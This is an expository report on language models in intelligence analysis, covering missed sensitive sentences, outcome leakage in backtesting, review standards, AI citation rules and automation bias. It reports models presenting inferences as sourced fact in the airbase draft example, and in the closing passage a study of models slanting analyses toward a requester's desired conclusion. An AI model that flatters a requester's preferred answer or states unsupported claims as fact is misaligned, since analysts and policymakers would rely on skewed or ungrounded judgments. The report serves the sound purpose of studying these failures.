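Larooij and Graus tested language models on 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House papers. The models had to find the 1,291 sentences that contained internal advice or opinion, which American law allows agencies to withhold. Qwen3.5 9B, a model small enough to run on an office computer, missed 54 per cent of them when given only a plain question. A second prompt told it to reason in steps and showed it five sentences from other batches of the papers that it had got wrong with the plain question, along with the correct answers. With this prompt it missed 20 per cent, or about 260 sentences, and wrongly flagged about 870 others. Google's larger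 Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 19 per cent with the plain question.

They also tested a setup in which one copy of the small model judged a sentence, a second judged it again given the first answer, and a third settled disagreements. This setup missed 60 per cent of the sensitive sentences, more than a single copy did. As with batch searches, it is safer to keep every sentence that any copy flags than to let other copies overrule the flag.

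### How hindsight enters a judgment

Missed secrets matter less when the documents stay inside the agency, but outcome leakage can spoil even an analysis that is only used internally. The war in the Middle East that began in February 2026 is a useful example because *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reconstructs its first days. On 28 February, Israel and the United States struck Iran, and Iran struck back. On 1 March, missiles flew towards British bases on Cyprus, and an oil refinery and a tanker were attacked. On 2 March, Qatar halted its energy production.

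Suppose an inspector wants to know whether analysts should have foreseen the Qatari halt on 1 March, and gives a new model every report available that day. The model's training text includes news of the halt and later articles explaining it. If those articles connect the halt with the tanker, the model will give the tanker report great weight and overlook fifty others that suggested business would continue as usual. It will then conclude that the signs were clear, which makes an analyst who put the chance at 20 per cent look careless. This hindsight is hard to detect because the model may never mention the halt and every report it cites is real.

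Even a faint memory of the outcome has a large effect. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leaked forecast as a mixture of an honest forecast and the true outcome, with a weight *w* on the outcome. If the honest forecast has a Brier score of *b*, leakage improves the score by

*b* × *w*(2 − *w*).

In the Qatari case, a forecast of 20 per cent made without knowledge of the outcome scores 0.64. If the model's memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60 per cent, the score falls to 0.16. That is three quarters of the improvement that knowing the answer would bring. The formula also implies that leakage distorts scores most where the outcome was surprising and the training text covered it well. Intelligence failures that lead to an inquiry often meet both conditions.

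The same hindsight distorts lessons for the future. If a model searches the files on five invasions for common warning signs, it may find that governments called up reservists before each one. That is of little use until somebody counts how often governments called up reservists and didn't invade, and those cases seldom have their own files.

### Before and after the training cutoff

Researchers measure leakage by comparing a model's performance on questions settled before its training cutoff, the date its training text ends, with its performance on questions settled afterwards. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what people knew before January 2023. The instruction closed 48 per cent of the performance gap between questions the models could have seen answered and questions they couldn't, but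 only 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics.

They also compared two models on questions settled in late 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions settled after both cutoffs. Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. Models trained to reason at length had larger gaps than the others, even though their explanations were 98.8 per cent free of forbidden knowledge.

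Zhang and Stadie warn against reading too much into such gaps. A model has more legitimate background knowledge about events near its cutoff, so it may forecast them better without remembering the outcome. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, and four still did better on the older questions. They prove that scores alone cannot separate this knowledge from leakage. To tell them apart, an investigator needs either a sudden jump in accuracy exactly at the cutoff or a comparable model that could not have seen the outcomes. With those methods they found one clear case of leakage, and no significant leakage at the cutoffs of five other models that a simple comparison of scores would have flagged. Part of DeepSeek's advantage may therefore also come from legitimate background knowledge.

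A date alone can lead a model to use hindsight. In *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026), 15 models received monthly economic data, some of it with false dates, and made market predictions. In all six models from 2026, the level of pessimism tended to depend on the date given, even when the data came from another period. Jia also found that the models' knowledge stopped as much as eight months before the cutoff their makers had stated, so a test that compares results before and after the cutoff can split the data at the wrong date.

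A model's apparent skill may not all come from memory. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that a model reading company transcripts could still predict investment after its training cutoff, but without the extra accuracy associated with memorised results.

### Possible remedies

One remedy is to hide names and dates. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) masked names in company transcripts from after a model's cutoff, so the model couldn't remember the outcomes. Masking still made its predictions of credit downgrades worse. News that a firm will dismiss 10,000 people means something different for a failing shop chain than for a rich technology company, and a model can't tell which it is reading about if the name and number are missing. Masking may also fail to hide the subject, since models can often identify it from the remaining text.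 If a masked report on Saddam Hussein keeps enough detail for a fair judgment, the model will probably recognise him.

A cleaner remedy is to train a model only on text from before the event. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did this with 54 billion tokens of historical English text. Their model answered 43 per cent of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77 per cent for a smaller modern model. Later text is also hard to keep out, because scanned books contain modern library stamps and notes. Another team's model, meant to contain no information from after 1930, correctly identified who was American president in 1936. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, found that such models were the best at recognising what people of a period would have written, but could not match commercial models at writing it.

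*DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models with yearly training cutoffs, which an agency could use to review more recent cases. For example, it could judge a 2015 assessment with a model whose training data ends in 2014. But if a weak model misses a warning sign, that doesn't show that a good analyst would have missed it too.

Cases whose outcome never became public should be less likely to appear in a model's training data, and agencies have many of them. Underwood and colleagues found some indirect support for this when they blanked out names in 60 passages from obscure old books and asked four modern models to fill them in. None of the 240 answers was right. No agency has published a similar test on secret cases, and public events can hint at secret outcomes. A model trained on accounts of a coup, for example, can guess how a secret plot against the same government ended.

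The search program needs a cutoff as well. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 questions and found that facts from after the cutoff often got through, for example on pages that had been updated since. An agency's own archive is easier to control if it records when each document arrived and keeps every version.

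### Replaying a crisis fairly

Li, Li and Zhou avoided most of these problems by working quickly. They used models whose training had ended before the war and finished their paper on 18 March 2026, while the fighting continued. For each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, they gave the models only news that was public by then and asked 42 questions with checkable answers.

Some models predicted escalation before the first strikes. Early on, the models tended to predict rapid containment, but their predictions later shifted towards a long war of attrition. They were more reliable on economics and supplies than on political signals. An inspector could use such a replay to compare what a careful reader might have concluded on 1 March with what the analysts wrote.

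Some hindsight remains even here. The researchers chose the 11 moments after they had happened, partly by asking five people in the region which events they remembered most vividly, and analysts on 28 February had no such list. The wording of a question can also hint at the answer, as *OracleProto* (2026) points out. "Will Qatar halt production this week?" singles out Qatar from a dozen countries that analysts were watching. It would be fairer to ask which countries, if any, might halt production, and the inspector should ask the same question about weeks when nothing happened.

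The replay also requires a model trained before the war, because the training text of newer models will cover the war. An agency that wants to examine its record on 2026 should keep a working copy of such a model.

### Choosing the documents and the question

Even without leakage, an analyst's choice of archive can decide the result. Underwood and colleagues include a question about how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A nationalist historian wrote in 1922 that Indians had introduced it themselves and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's memorandum. A colonial commission wrote in 1882 that Macaulay had been decisive. A model could summarise each source faithfully and give opposite answers.

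Archives are incomplete before anyone searches them. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016) describes gaps in the State Department's cables from the 1970s. Officials had withdrawn the text of 410,539 cables, and archivists had chosen not to preserve large groups of cables on visas, personnel and finance. A model searching the remaining cables for visa fraud would find little, however common the fraud was. The withdrawn cables were no more likely to have been classified Secret than the released ones (5.2 per cent against 5.3), so analysts can't assume that only the most sensitive material is missing.

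Surviving records may also contain official lies. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) collects 500 disputed events for testing models, including the Kyshtym nuclear disaster of 1957, which Soviet officials ignored or called a small industrial accident. A model given only their files will probably repeat that description.

In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025), models' verdicts on disputed claims changed with the question's format and language (Romanian, Hungarian or Russian). They also varied when researchers repeated the same question. As with labelling instructions, an office under political pressure could keep asking until it got the answer it wanted.

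A second team can catch this only if the first keeps a full record of the documents it used, the searches and exclusions that produced that list, every wording it tried, and the answers from every run, including those it rejected. The second team also needs the same model, which a commercial supplier may replace within months. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) published their model with fixed weights (the numbers inside the model) so that others can repeat their results. Even identical weights may not be enough. Jia found that one main result became unstable when the same model ran at a different numerical precision, so the record should also include the technical settings.

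With all of this, the second team can check whether the first reported its analysis honestly. To check whether the conclusion is right, the second team should also select its own records from the archive and write its own question before it sees the first team's answer.

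## Review before a report is released

An agency can't put a second team on every report, but it can have several people with different knowledge review each draft before anyone outside the office reads it. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, the directive known as ICD 206, defines a finished product as one that an agency's analysts create, that the agency has "reviewed or validated", and that goes to readers outside the agency. But neither ICD 206 nor ICD 203, the directive on analytic standards, specifies how many people must read a draft, and neither mentions AI. Both date from 2015, when "reviewed" presumably meant reviewed by a person. The stages below are typical, but agencies vary them.

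### One paragraph from draft to release

Suppose an analyst has a language model summarise 200 reports on the airbase with forty aircraft. The model returns this paragraph, with numbered sources for the first two sentences:

> The northern base now holds forty aircraft, up from ten a year ago. Three sources report that the air force has cancelled all leave in May. The president has decided to attack, and we judge with high confidence that an attack before June is likely. Washington should send air defences.

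The analyst opens the cited reports. The satellite photograph supports the aircraft count, but the reports on leave contain only the claim that the air force "may" cancel it, so the analyst corrects the sentence. The analyst will probably miss a message about runway repairs at another base, which would provide an innocent explanation for the extra aircraft, because the search program never retrieved it and there is no citation to open. Software may also have narrowed the material before the search. The Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) notes, for example, that the FBI uses AI in evaluating and prioritising tips.

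A supervisor checks the paragraph's reasoning and asks who reported the president's decision. The model inferred the decision from the aircraft and no source reported it, so the supervisor tells the analyst to rewrite it as a judgment. But the supervisor is unlikely to open the source reports, and would probably take the three numbers in the endnotes for three separate sources.

The draft then goes to specialists and other agencies. The agency that runs the informants recognises that all three reports come from one man who spoke to three officers, a case of circular reporting. Consultation offers little protection against a mistake that everyone shares. If every agency relies on the same machine translation, which turned "training" into "leave", they will all misunderstand what the informant said.

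Finally, an authorised official compares the paragraph with last month's report, which called an attack very unlikely, and asks for an explanation of the change. The official also deletes the advice about air defences, because intelligence agencies do not recommend policy. Nothing on the page would reveal that the informant made the story up for money. The released version might be:

> The northern base holds forty aircraft, up from ten a year ago. One source with indirect access says the air force may cancel leave in May. We judge that an attack before June is unlikely, but more likely than we thought last month because of the additional aircraft. Our confidence is low because we have little evidence of the president's intentions.

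The reviewers have made this paragraph far better, but they improved only what they could see. It still doesn't mention the runway repairs, and the sentence about leave may still be false.

### Routine reports, the daily brief and estimates

For a routine report, the office's own managers can usually give final approval. An item for the President's Daily Brief also goes through review by the brief's staff, and often has to be ready by the next morning. This short deadline makes a model's speed most attractive for these items, but it also leaves specialists the least time to object.

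A National Intelligence Estimate, the most formal kind of community-wide assessment, can take months. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts at ODNI, coordinates the draft, representatives of the agencies argue over the text, and the agencies' heads consider it before release. An agency that disagrees can have its dissent printed. ICD 203 also requires analysts to bring significant differences between agencies to readers' attention. A model that merges the agencies' comments into one text could easily reduce a dissent to a minor qualification. If the agencies all used the same model, they might also disagree less, and readers would mistake that for independent agreement.

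### The analytic standards

ICD 203 allows analysts to adapt its standards to a report's purpose and deadline, so a morning brief need not resemble an estimate. As ODNI sets them out, analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also follow nine rules of tradecraft, the craft of sound analysis:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources.
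2. Express and explain uncertainty.
3. Separate intelligence information from assumptions and judgments.
4. Analyse alternatives.
5. Be relevant to the reader and address implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain how judgments have changed or stayed the same.
8. Make accurate judgments, including difficult ones.
9. Use visual information where it helps.

The directive's basic text dates from 2 January 2015. ODNI amended it in 2022 to strengthen the ombuds, an official who handles analysts' complaints, and later amended it again to require annual training in the standards. According to a list of ODNI directives, ICD 206 dates from 22 January 2015 and its supplement on open-source material, ICS 206-01, from 2 December 2024. All three remained on ODNI's official list in spring 2026, although the office was reviewing its policies.

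AI makes it harder to describe sources well. The rule on describing sources covers a source's access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance of deliberate deception. A summary tends to describe a satellite photograph and a paid informant in the same tone. ICD 206 requires analysts to take the description of a secret source from the original report, and to indicate and explain any substantial change. If a model shortens "untested source with indirect access" to "a source with access", it has made a substantial change without indicating it.

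Analysts must choose their probability words from the official scale and explain what makes them unsure and what new information would change the judgment. A model can attach "low confidence because reporting is limited" to almost any topic. Under ICD 203, confidence is the analyst's own, based on the evidence, the logic and the analyst's understanding of the subject. An analyst who can't explain the confidence level without consulting the model has not met that standard, even if the model's wording sounds sensible.

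Models also blur the line between fact and judgment, as with the president's "decision". They can also add claims from their training text, such as that this air force usually holds exercises in May, which the 2015 text did not anticipate. Such a claim is not intelligence information, since no report contains it, and the analyst never consciously assumed it. The analyst has to find a source for it, declare it an assumption or delete it.

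A model can easily list alternative explanations, but it may do so after it has already reached a conclusion. The draft may then discuss a storm or a military exercise as a possible explanation, even though neither possibility influenced the judgment. Under ICD 203, analysts should also name the signs that would make each alternative more or less likely. A supervisor can then ask which observation would have led the analyst to judge that the activity was an exercise rather than an attack.

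Independence from politics may be the hardest standard to check by reading a finished draft. It forbids shaping an assessment to support a policy or please an audience. As with labels and historical questions, an office can reword its instructions to a model until the answer suits its minister. Reviewers normally see only the draft the office kept, so they would need to see the instructions and the rejected answers to notice the rewording.

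### Citing sources, including AI

ICD 206 requires a numbered endnote wherever the text cites a source directly or a judgment depends on one. The note gives the information's producer, date and classification, with enough detail for a reader to find it. Analysts should cite the most original usable source. The directive also strongly encourages them to add a summary of the whole source base, including which sources matter most and which conflict. In the airbase report, the summary should state that everything about leave comes from one man.

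In a crisis, an agency may release a report without full sourcing, as long as it reissues the report with the sources as soon as feasible and within 30 days. By then the reader may have acted on the first version. AI drafts written in a hurry also need citations the most, because the analyst found the error about leave by checking citations.

If a model condensed 200 reports and the analyst cites only the photograph and the informant, readers can check both sources but won't know that a model selected them. ICS 206-01 addresses this problem for open-source material. Federal News Network reported that the standard applies to analysis across the intelligence community and replaced an unpublished version from 2017. According to Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*, the earlier version did not mention AI, while the new one treats an AI tool as a source that analysts must describe, much as they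 would describe a person's access and reliability.

Zubic's checklist in *ICS 206–01* includes the tool's name, the model version, relevant settings, the origin of the training data, and performance figures such as precision and recall. The performance figures could be very useful if somebody measured them on a similar collection, since precision depends on how rare the relevant documents are. Commercial suppliers seldom disclose enough about their training data to fill in that part of the citation.

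Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* quotes the standard's example for generative AI. The example names an imaginary platform, TalkXYZ, and includes the prompt, which requests a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A reader can see what the user wanted, but not whether anyone opened the citations or whether they existed.

The amount of documentation required also depends on the type of product. Pangea Research explains that a full open-source assessment needs citations and descriptions of source quality, a curated report such as a daily media summary needs only to identify its sources, and an internal database needs no formal citations. A table from a batch run would probably count as an internal database, so it could have the least documentation even if a later assessment depends on it.

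The larger gap is in the rules for secret material. ICS 206-01 covers public and commercial information, so it does not apply to a model's summary of intercepted calls. ICD 206 lets agencies refer new kinds of source to ODNI for guidance, so ODNI could extend the AI rules to secret material without rewriting the directive. Until it does, an analyst could reasonably follow the open-source rules and cite both the intercept and the model.

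Reviewers can investigate a citation only while the record behind it exists. ICD 206 requires agencies to keep short-lived sources, including "a chat session transcript", for at least a year if no other system stores them. For an estimate, the period is five years or as long as its judgments remain valid, whichever is shorter. "Chat session transcript" presumably referred to chats between people, but it also fits a conversation with a model. Once the period ends, an inspector may have the report but no way to reconstruct how the model contributed.

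### Using AI to check drafts

The CIA plans to have its AI "coworkers" compare drafts with tradecraft standards, Defense One reported from Ellis's April speech. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* adds that the tools are meant to help verify findings, while people keep making the important decisions. How to verify that a model itself complies with tradecraft standards is still an open question inside the government, and an Air Force intelligence office proposes it as a research topic in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*.

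Each standard has a part that is visible in the draft and a part that depends on the world outside it.

| Standard | What a model can check | What it cannot establish from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | A citation is missing, or a quoted passage does not exist | Whether the informant lied |
| Uncertainty | A probability word is not on the official scale | Whether the probability is right |
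| Fact and judgment | "Has decided" appears without a source | What the president has really decided |
| Alternatives | The draft considers only one explanation | Whether the true explanation is on the list |
| Change | The judgment differs from last month's | Which of the two judgments is correct |
| Politics | The draft recommends a policy | Whether somebody chose the question to suit one |

An ordinary program could match endnotes to sources, or find sentences that give both a confidence level and a probability, more reliably than a language model. A language model is more useful for judging whether a cited passage supports a claim. It will make mistakes, as tired analysts do, but it can read every citation in a long report.

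A checker could greatly reduce the share of drafts that contain unsupported claims. Suppose a draft has 20 cited sentences, each with a 2 per cent chance of lacking real support. If the errors are independent, about 33 per cent of such drafts contain at least one. A checker that catches 80 per cent of the unsupported sentences reduces that to about 8 per cent. But if it shares the drafting model's misunderstandings and catches only 20 per cent, the figure falls only to about 28 per cent. An agency should therefore test the checker on errors that its own drafting tool makes, rather than on easily recognised errors planted by testers.

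Analysts can also learn to satisfy an automatic checker without fixing the underlying problem. If a draft fails because a judgment has no citation, the quickest repair is to add one that looks relevant, and a drafting model can do that in a second. Drafts will then have fewer missing citations but more bad ones. Supervisors should at least see what the checker flagged and how the analyst fixed it. There are also experiments that bear on how carefully they will read a draft that has already passed an automatic check.

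Deception by a source is the clearest limit on what a model can catch in review. A model may detect that an informant's story conflicts with a photograph or with the informant's earlier reports. But if the lie is consistent and nothing else in the files contradicts it, rereading them will not expose it. Someone has to meet the informant again, find a second source or obtain new satellite images.

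### Evaluation and complaints after release

ICD 203 gives ODNI's deputy director for mission integration the job of evaluating finished reports from across the intelligence community. Each year the deputy selects regions or subjects for review, then reports the findings to Congress and the agencies. Each agency must also run its own evaluation programme and report on it to ODNI each year.

ODNI's reviews have covered hundreds of reports, which is enough to find common problems, such as poor descriptions of sources, but may not be enough to find rare ones. If one report in 500 contained a serious fabrication by a model, a random sample of 400 would miss every such report about 45 per cent of the time. ODNI also selects reports by subject, so evaluators are even less likely to find an error in a neglected subject. Like the supervisor, evaluators who judge a report by its text can't see what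 the model left out.

Analysts may notice problems that evaluators miss, and they can complain to the ODNI Analytic Ombuds. The ombuds can advise them, arbitrate and open inquiries into bias or political pressure. An analyst at another agency must normally use that agency's procedures first, but can go directly to the ombuds if those procedures would not protect confidentiality. The ombuds holds no other post at ODNI and works independently, but reports to the deputy director who runs the evaluations.

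Complaints about politicized analysis can allege bias in any direction. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, an ombudsman found in 2021 that CIA officials had breached the standards by playing down intelligence on Chinese election interference because they opposed the president's policies. An analyst could make a similar complaint about the use of a model, for example if managers kept changing its instructions until it produced a draft they liked. Access to the record of those instructions would help the ombuds.

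ODNI has shrunk considerably since August 2025, when it announced a cut of more than 40 per cent (ODNI, 2025). 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* reported that Gabbard listed "upholding tradecraft standards" among the smaller office's purposes. The plan also dissolved three specialist centres and moved their work to the National Intelligence Council and the Mission Integration directorate. This gave Mission Integration, which is responsible for evaluations, more work.

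Further cuts followed in June 2026 under Bill Pulte. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* that roughly 50 people were removed within days, and in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* that staff on loan from other agencies were sent back. Jay Clayton has since begun to reverse these changes. Palmer (2026) writes in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* that Clayton wants to restore the office's traditional functions, and Lynch (2026) writes in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* that he has asked some of the loaned staff to return.

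ICD 203 still requires the evaluation programme and the ombuds's office, but it is unclear how much of either survived all this. Analysts also have to be willing to use them. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that people in the intelligence community are learning from firings and lost clearances to stay silent. If that is right, analysts need a confidential ombuds more than before but will probably bring it fewer concerns.

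### The CIA's withdrawal of 19 reports

On 20 February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports from the past decade. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints from outside the agencies, had identified the reports. A CIA review led by Ellis agreed that they fell short of the standards and were not independent of politics. Hoodline's *D.C. Spy Shake-Up as CIA Yanks 17 Biased Reports After Probe* (2026), citing the New York Times, says the board reviewed about 300 reports, leading to 17 retractions and two revisions.

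Nothing suggests that AI wrote any of the reports. The CIA published redacted versions of three, all written before ChatGPT was released. They cover pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (January 2015), shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic (July 2020), and women's role in white extremist recruitment (October 2021).

Supporters see the withdrawals as overdue enforcement. An agency that never retracts anything gives its analysts little reason to take the standards seriously. Ratcliffe said there was no room for bias in the CIA's work and that the agency had a duty to correct the record. *Biased Spies* (2026), from the conservative outlet PJ Media, cites a CIA official's statement that career staff also reviewed the reports first. In CNN's *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (2026), Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair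 of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision and said he had been sending back such reports for years because "they contain no intelligence".

Critics consider the withdrawals themselves political. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, argues that intelligence professionals, not a politically appointed board, should make such judgments (*Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, published by his office in 2026). Brian O'Neill, a former executive reviewer of the President's Daily Brief, read the three published reports and found clear judgments, cited reporting and no policy advice. In *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, published in The Contrarian, he argues that a politically sensitive subject is not evidence of bias, and that analysts will learn to avoid conclusions that bring punishment.

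The critics have the better case on the three published reports. In its announcement, the CIA did not identify any passage that breaks a particular rule. It said the reports departed from "the President's expectations" of independence, which is an odd way to measure independence from politics. Cotton's complaint is about relevance, which is a different standard, and a report that seems useless in 2026 may have answered a question that officials were asking in 2015. The contraceptives report came out during Trump's first term, so interest in these subjects was not limited to Democratic administrations. But outsiders can't judge the other 16 reports, and the three published ones are redacted, so the evidence doesn't show that every withdrawal was wrong. The figure of 19 reports out of about 300 also doesn't mean that 6 per cent of the CIA's work is biased, because the announcement does not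 explain how the board chose what to read.

ODNI had made a similar accusation in 2025, when it closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote a long-range forecast called Global Trends. ODNI alleged that the group's latest draft broke tradecraft standards to promote an agenda that "ran counter to" the president's national security priorities. Promoting an agenda would breach ICD 203, but the standard exists partly to protect analysts whose conclusions conflict with the president's priorities.

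A report is harder to withdraw once language models have used it. Hoodline says the CIA removed some reports from its database, while PJ Media says the 17 retracted reports were permanently deleted. ICD 206 requires agencies to retain the reports it covers as documents of record, so a retraction should take a report out of ordinary searches but leave an archived copy. The agency also has to remove the report from any collection that a model searches and trace the summaries that already used it. Those summaries may include the report's conclusions without its title, and the agency can then find them only through a record of what the model retrieved.

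The dispute over bias also affects the planned AI checker, because its developers will have to tell it what counts as bias. The CIA has not said that it will use the 19 reports as examples. If it did, the tool might learn to flag subjects such as contraception instead of slanted reasoning, and it would do this to every draft before a colleague had read it. To test for this, the agency could use pairs of drafts with equally good evidence and the same reasoning, where one conclusion supports the president's policy and the other undermines it, and check whether the tool treats both alike.

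## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Even a fair automatic checker only passes its findings to a person. Most other safeguards also depend on a person to reject the model's errors, such as an analyst who opens a citation or a supervisor who questions a judgment. Psychologists have studied for decades how well people do this with other machines, with mixed results. Few experiments have tested national-security staff, so much of the evidence comes from other fields.

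### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own evidence should cast doubt on it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) says it causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by leaving "has cancelled all leave" in the airbase report although the source says "may". In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out, for example by overlooking a drone shipment mentioned in a message that the model marked irrelevant.

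People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct output in favour of their own judgment, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not believe it.

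Intelligence agencies have leaned towards distrusting AI before. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the American think tank SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, reported that managers had banned or severely limited generative AI because they worried about its technical flaws and unclear legal position. Some also doubted that it could add much to expert analysts' work. A ban prevents errors of commission, but it also means that nobody finds out what the model would have caught. The same office can trust AI too little in one task and too much in another, for instance by refusing to use good machine translations while trusting bad summaries.

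### An experiment at West Point

Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on future military officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had seven or ten seconds to decide from a picture whether an aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's. They judged by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After answering, they received a recommendation from what the researchers described as an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their minds. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

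When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8 per cent chance of switching to it, and members of the public 18 per cent. These estimates cover the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves, and adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. A simpler comparison in the paper's results gives 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but it appears to include rounds with correct advice. In practice rounds, the public scored 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and the cadets 77 per cent. Practice scores did not predict who followed the wrong advice, even though people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice.

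Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that distrust was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful because they counted participants as following advice only if they switched their answer, and they appear to have included rounds in which the advice matched the first answer. The cadets received AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, which for 236 people playing five easier rounds each comes to about 519, close to the 516 trials in the analysis. If the matching rounds were included, a cadet who answered correctly, received correct advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected the advice.

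The result for wrong advice is more solid, but it doesn't give a rate for intelligence analysts. Looking at a wing for seven seconds is very different from reading a report for an hour, and the cadets lacked years of experience. They also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which probably made them harder to sway. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, which are the main danger in batch analysis. Even a low rate of accepting wrong statements can let errors through when there are many to catch. If a reviewer has an 8 per cent chance of accepting each wrong statement, and the errors are independent, at least one of 20 will get through about 81 per cent of the time.

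### Workload, fluent prose and expertise

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reviews research that found people skip independent checks more often when they have a lot to think about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. An analyst can often accept a sentence with one click but may have to open a file on another network to correct it. Someone with an hour to review 10,000 hours of media can't check most of it, however sceptical they are.

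A more accurate model can make reviewers worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an old model gets 10 per cent of statements wrong and a wary reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors, leaving 2 per cent of statements wrong in the final report. A new model gets only 3 per cent wrong, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches 30 per cent of the errors. The final report is no better, with 2.1 per cent of statements wrong, although an agency that tested only the model would expect a large improvement.

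Language models pose a difficulty that older warning systems did not, because they explain their advice fluently, which makes it more credible. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people who had fluent AI help felt they understood a subject well but learned the least. Supervisors may also lose a useful clue. Human analysts often write vaguely or clumsily when they are unsure, but a model can write as smoothly about a claim with no sources as about one with five.

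Expertise seems to help reviewers catch AI errors. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without it had experts do a task from their own field. Many of the others used paid online workers, who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker in those of the nine studies that used experts on realistic tasks.

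This is a good reason not to apply the worst laboratory results directly to intelligence agencies. But an expert on a country's air force may not know how a search program loses documents, and a supervisor often reviews work on countries they have never studied. Experts can also lose confidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, Whyte (2025) put American national-security decision-makers through a simulated crisis. According to the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte works, they were more hesitant and doubted their own abilities more when AI alone was behind the attack than when human hackers were, with or without AI's help. The experiment doesn't measure automation bias, because AI was the opponent and gave no advice, but it does suggest that beliefs about AI's power can unsettle experienced people.

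### Explanations, confidence labels and source links

Asking a model to explain its output can increase over-reliance, but *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. This suggests that a link to the exact passage should help, because an analyst can compare "may cancel leave" with the original in a minute. Three paragraphs on why a president will probably attack are less useful, because checking them takes nearly as much work as making the assessment. However, this evidence for source links is indirect, and someone has to open the links for them to help.

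Confidence labels influence some people. In some rounds of the West Point experiment, the researchers said that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing, and in others that testing was still under way. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, and cared little whether it was human or AI. The public hardly reacted to the label. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as a sign of good judgment, and it would be sensible to prefer a tested system in real life. But the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the "tested" adviser in the experiment was no more likely to be right.

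An agency should check its model's confidence scores before showing them to analysts. If the model gives a set of statements about intercepted messages a score of 90 per cent, about nine in ten should turn out to be correct. Scores that are accurate for public news articles may be inaccurate for coded messages, and would then mislead cautious staff who have learned to rely on them.

### When a manager wants a particular answer

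Reviewers have an even harder job when the person giving the instructions has influenced the model's conclusion. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested this on 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They made up about 14,500 price records for 50 imaginary hospitals, 18 of which had merged, so they knew the right answer. Prices rose gradually by 7 to 10 per cent in three departments and did not change in the other three, for an average rise of 4.17 per cent by the end. A competent but simpler analysis that averaged over the whole period since the merger would find a rise of about 2 per cent.

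Allen and Peterson gave each model the same data with three versions of a request. The neutral version began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices". The other two began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" and "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". They ran each version 30 times per model, or 15 times for Google's more expensive models. They then repeated everything with the hospitals relabelled as shops, which brought the total to 2,160 responses.

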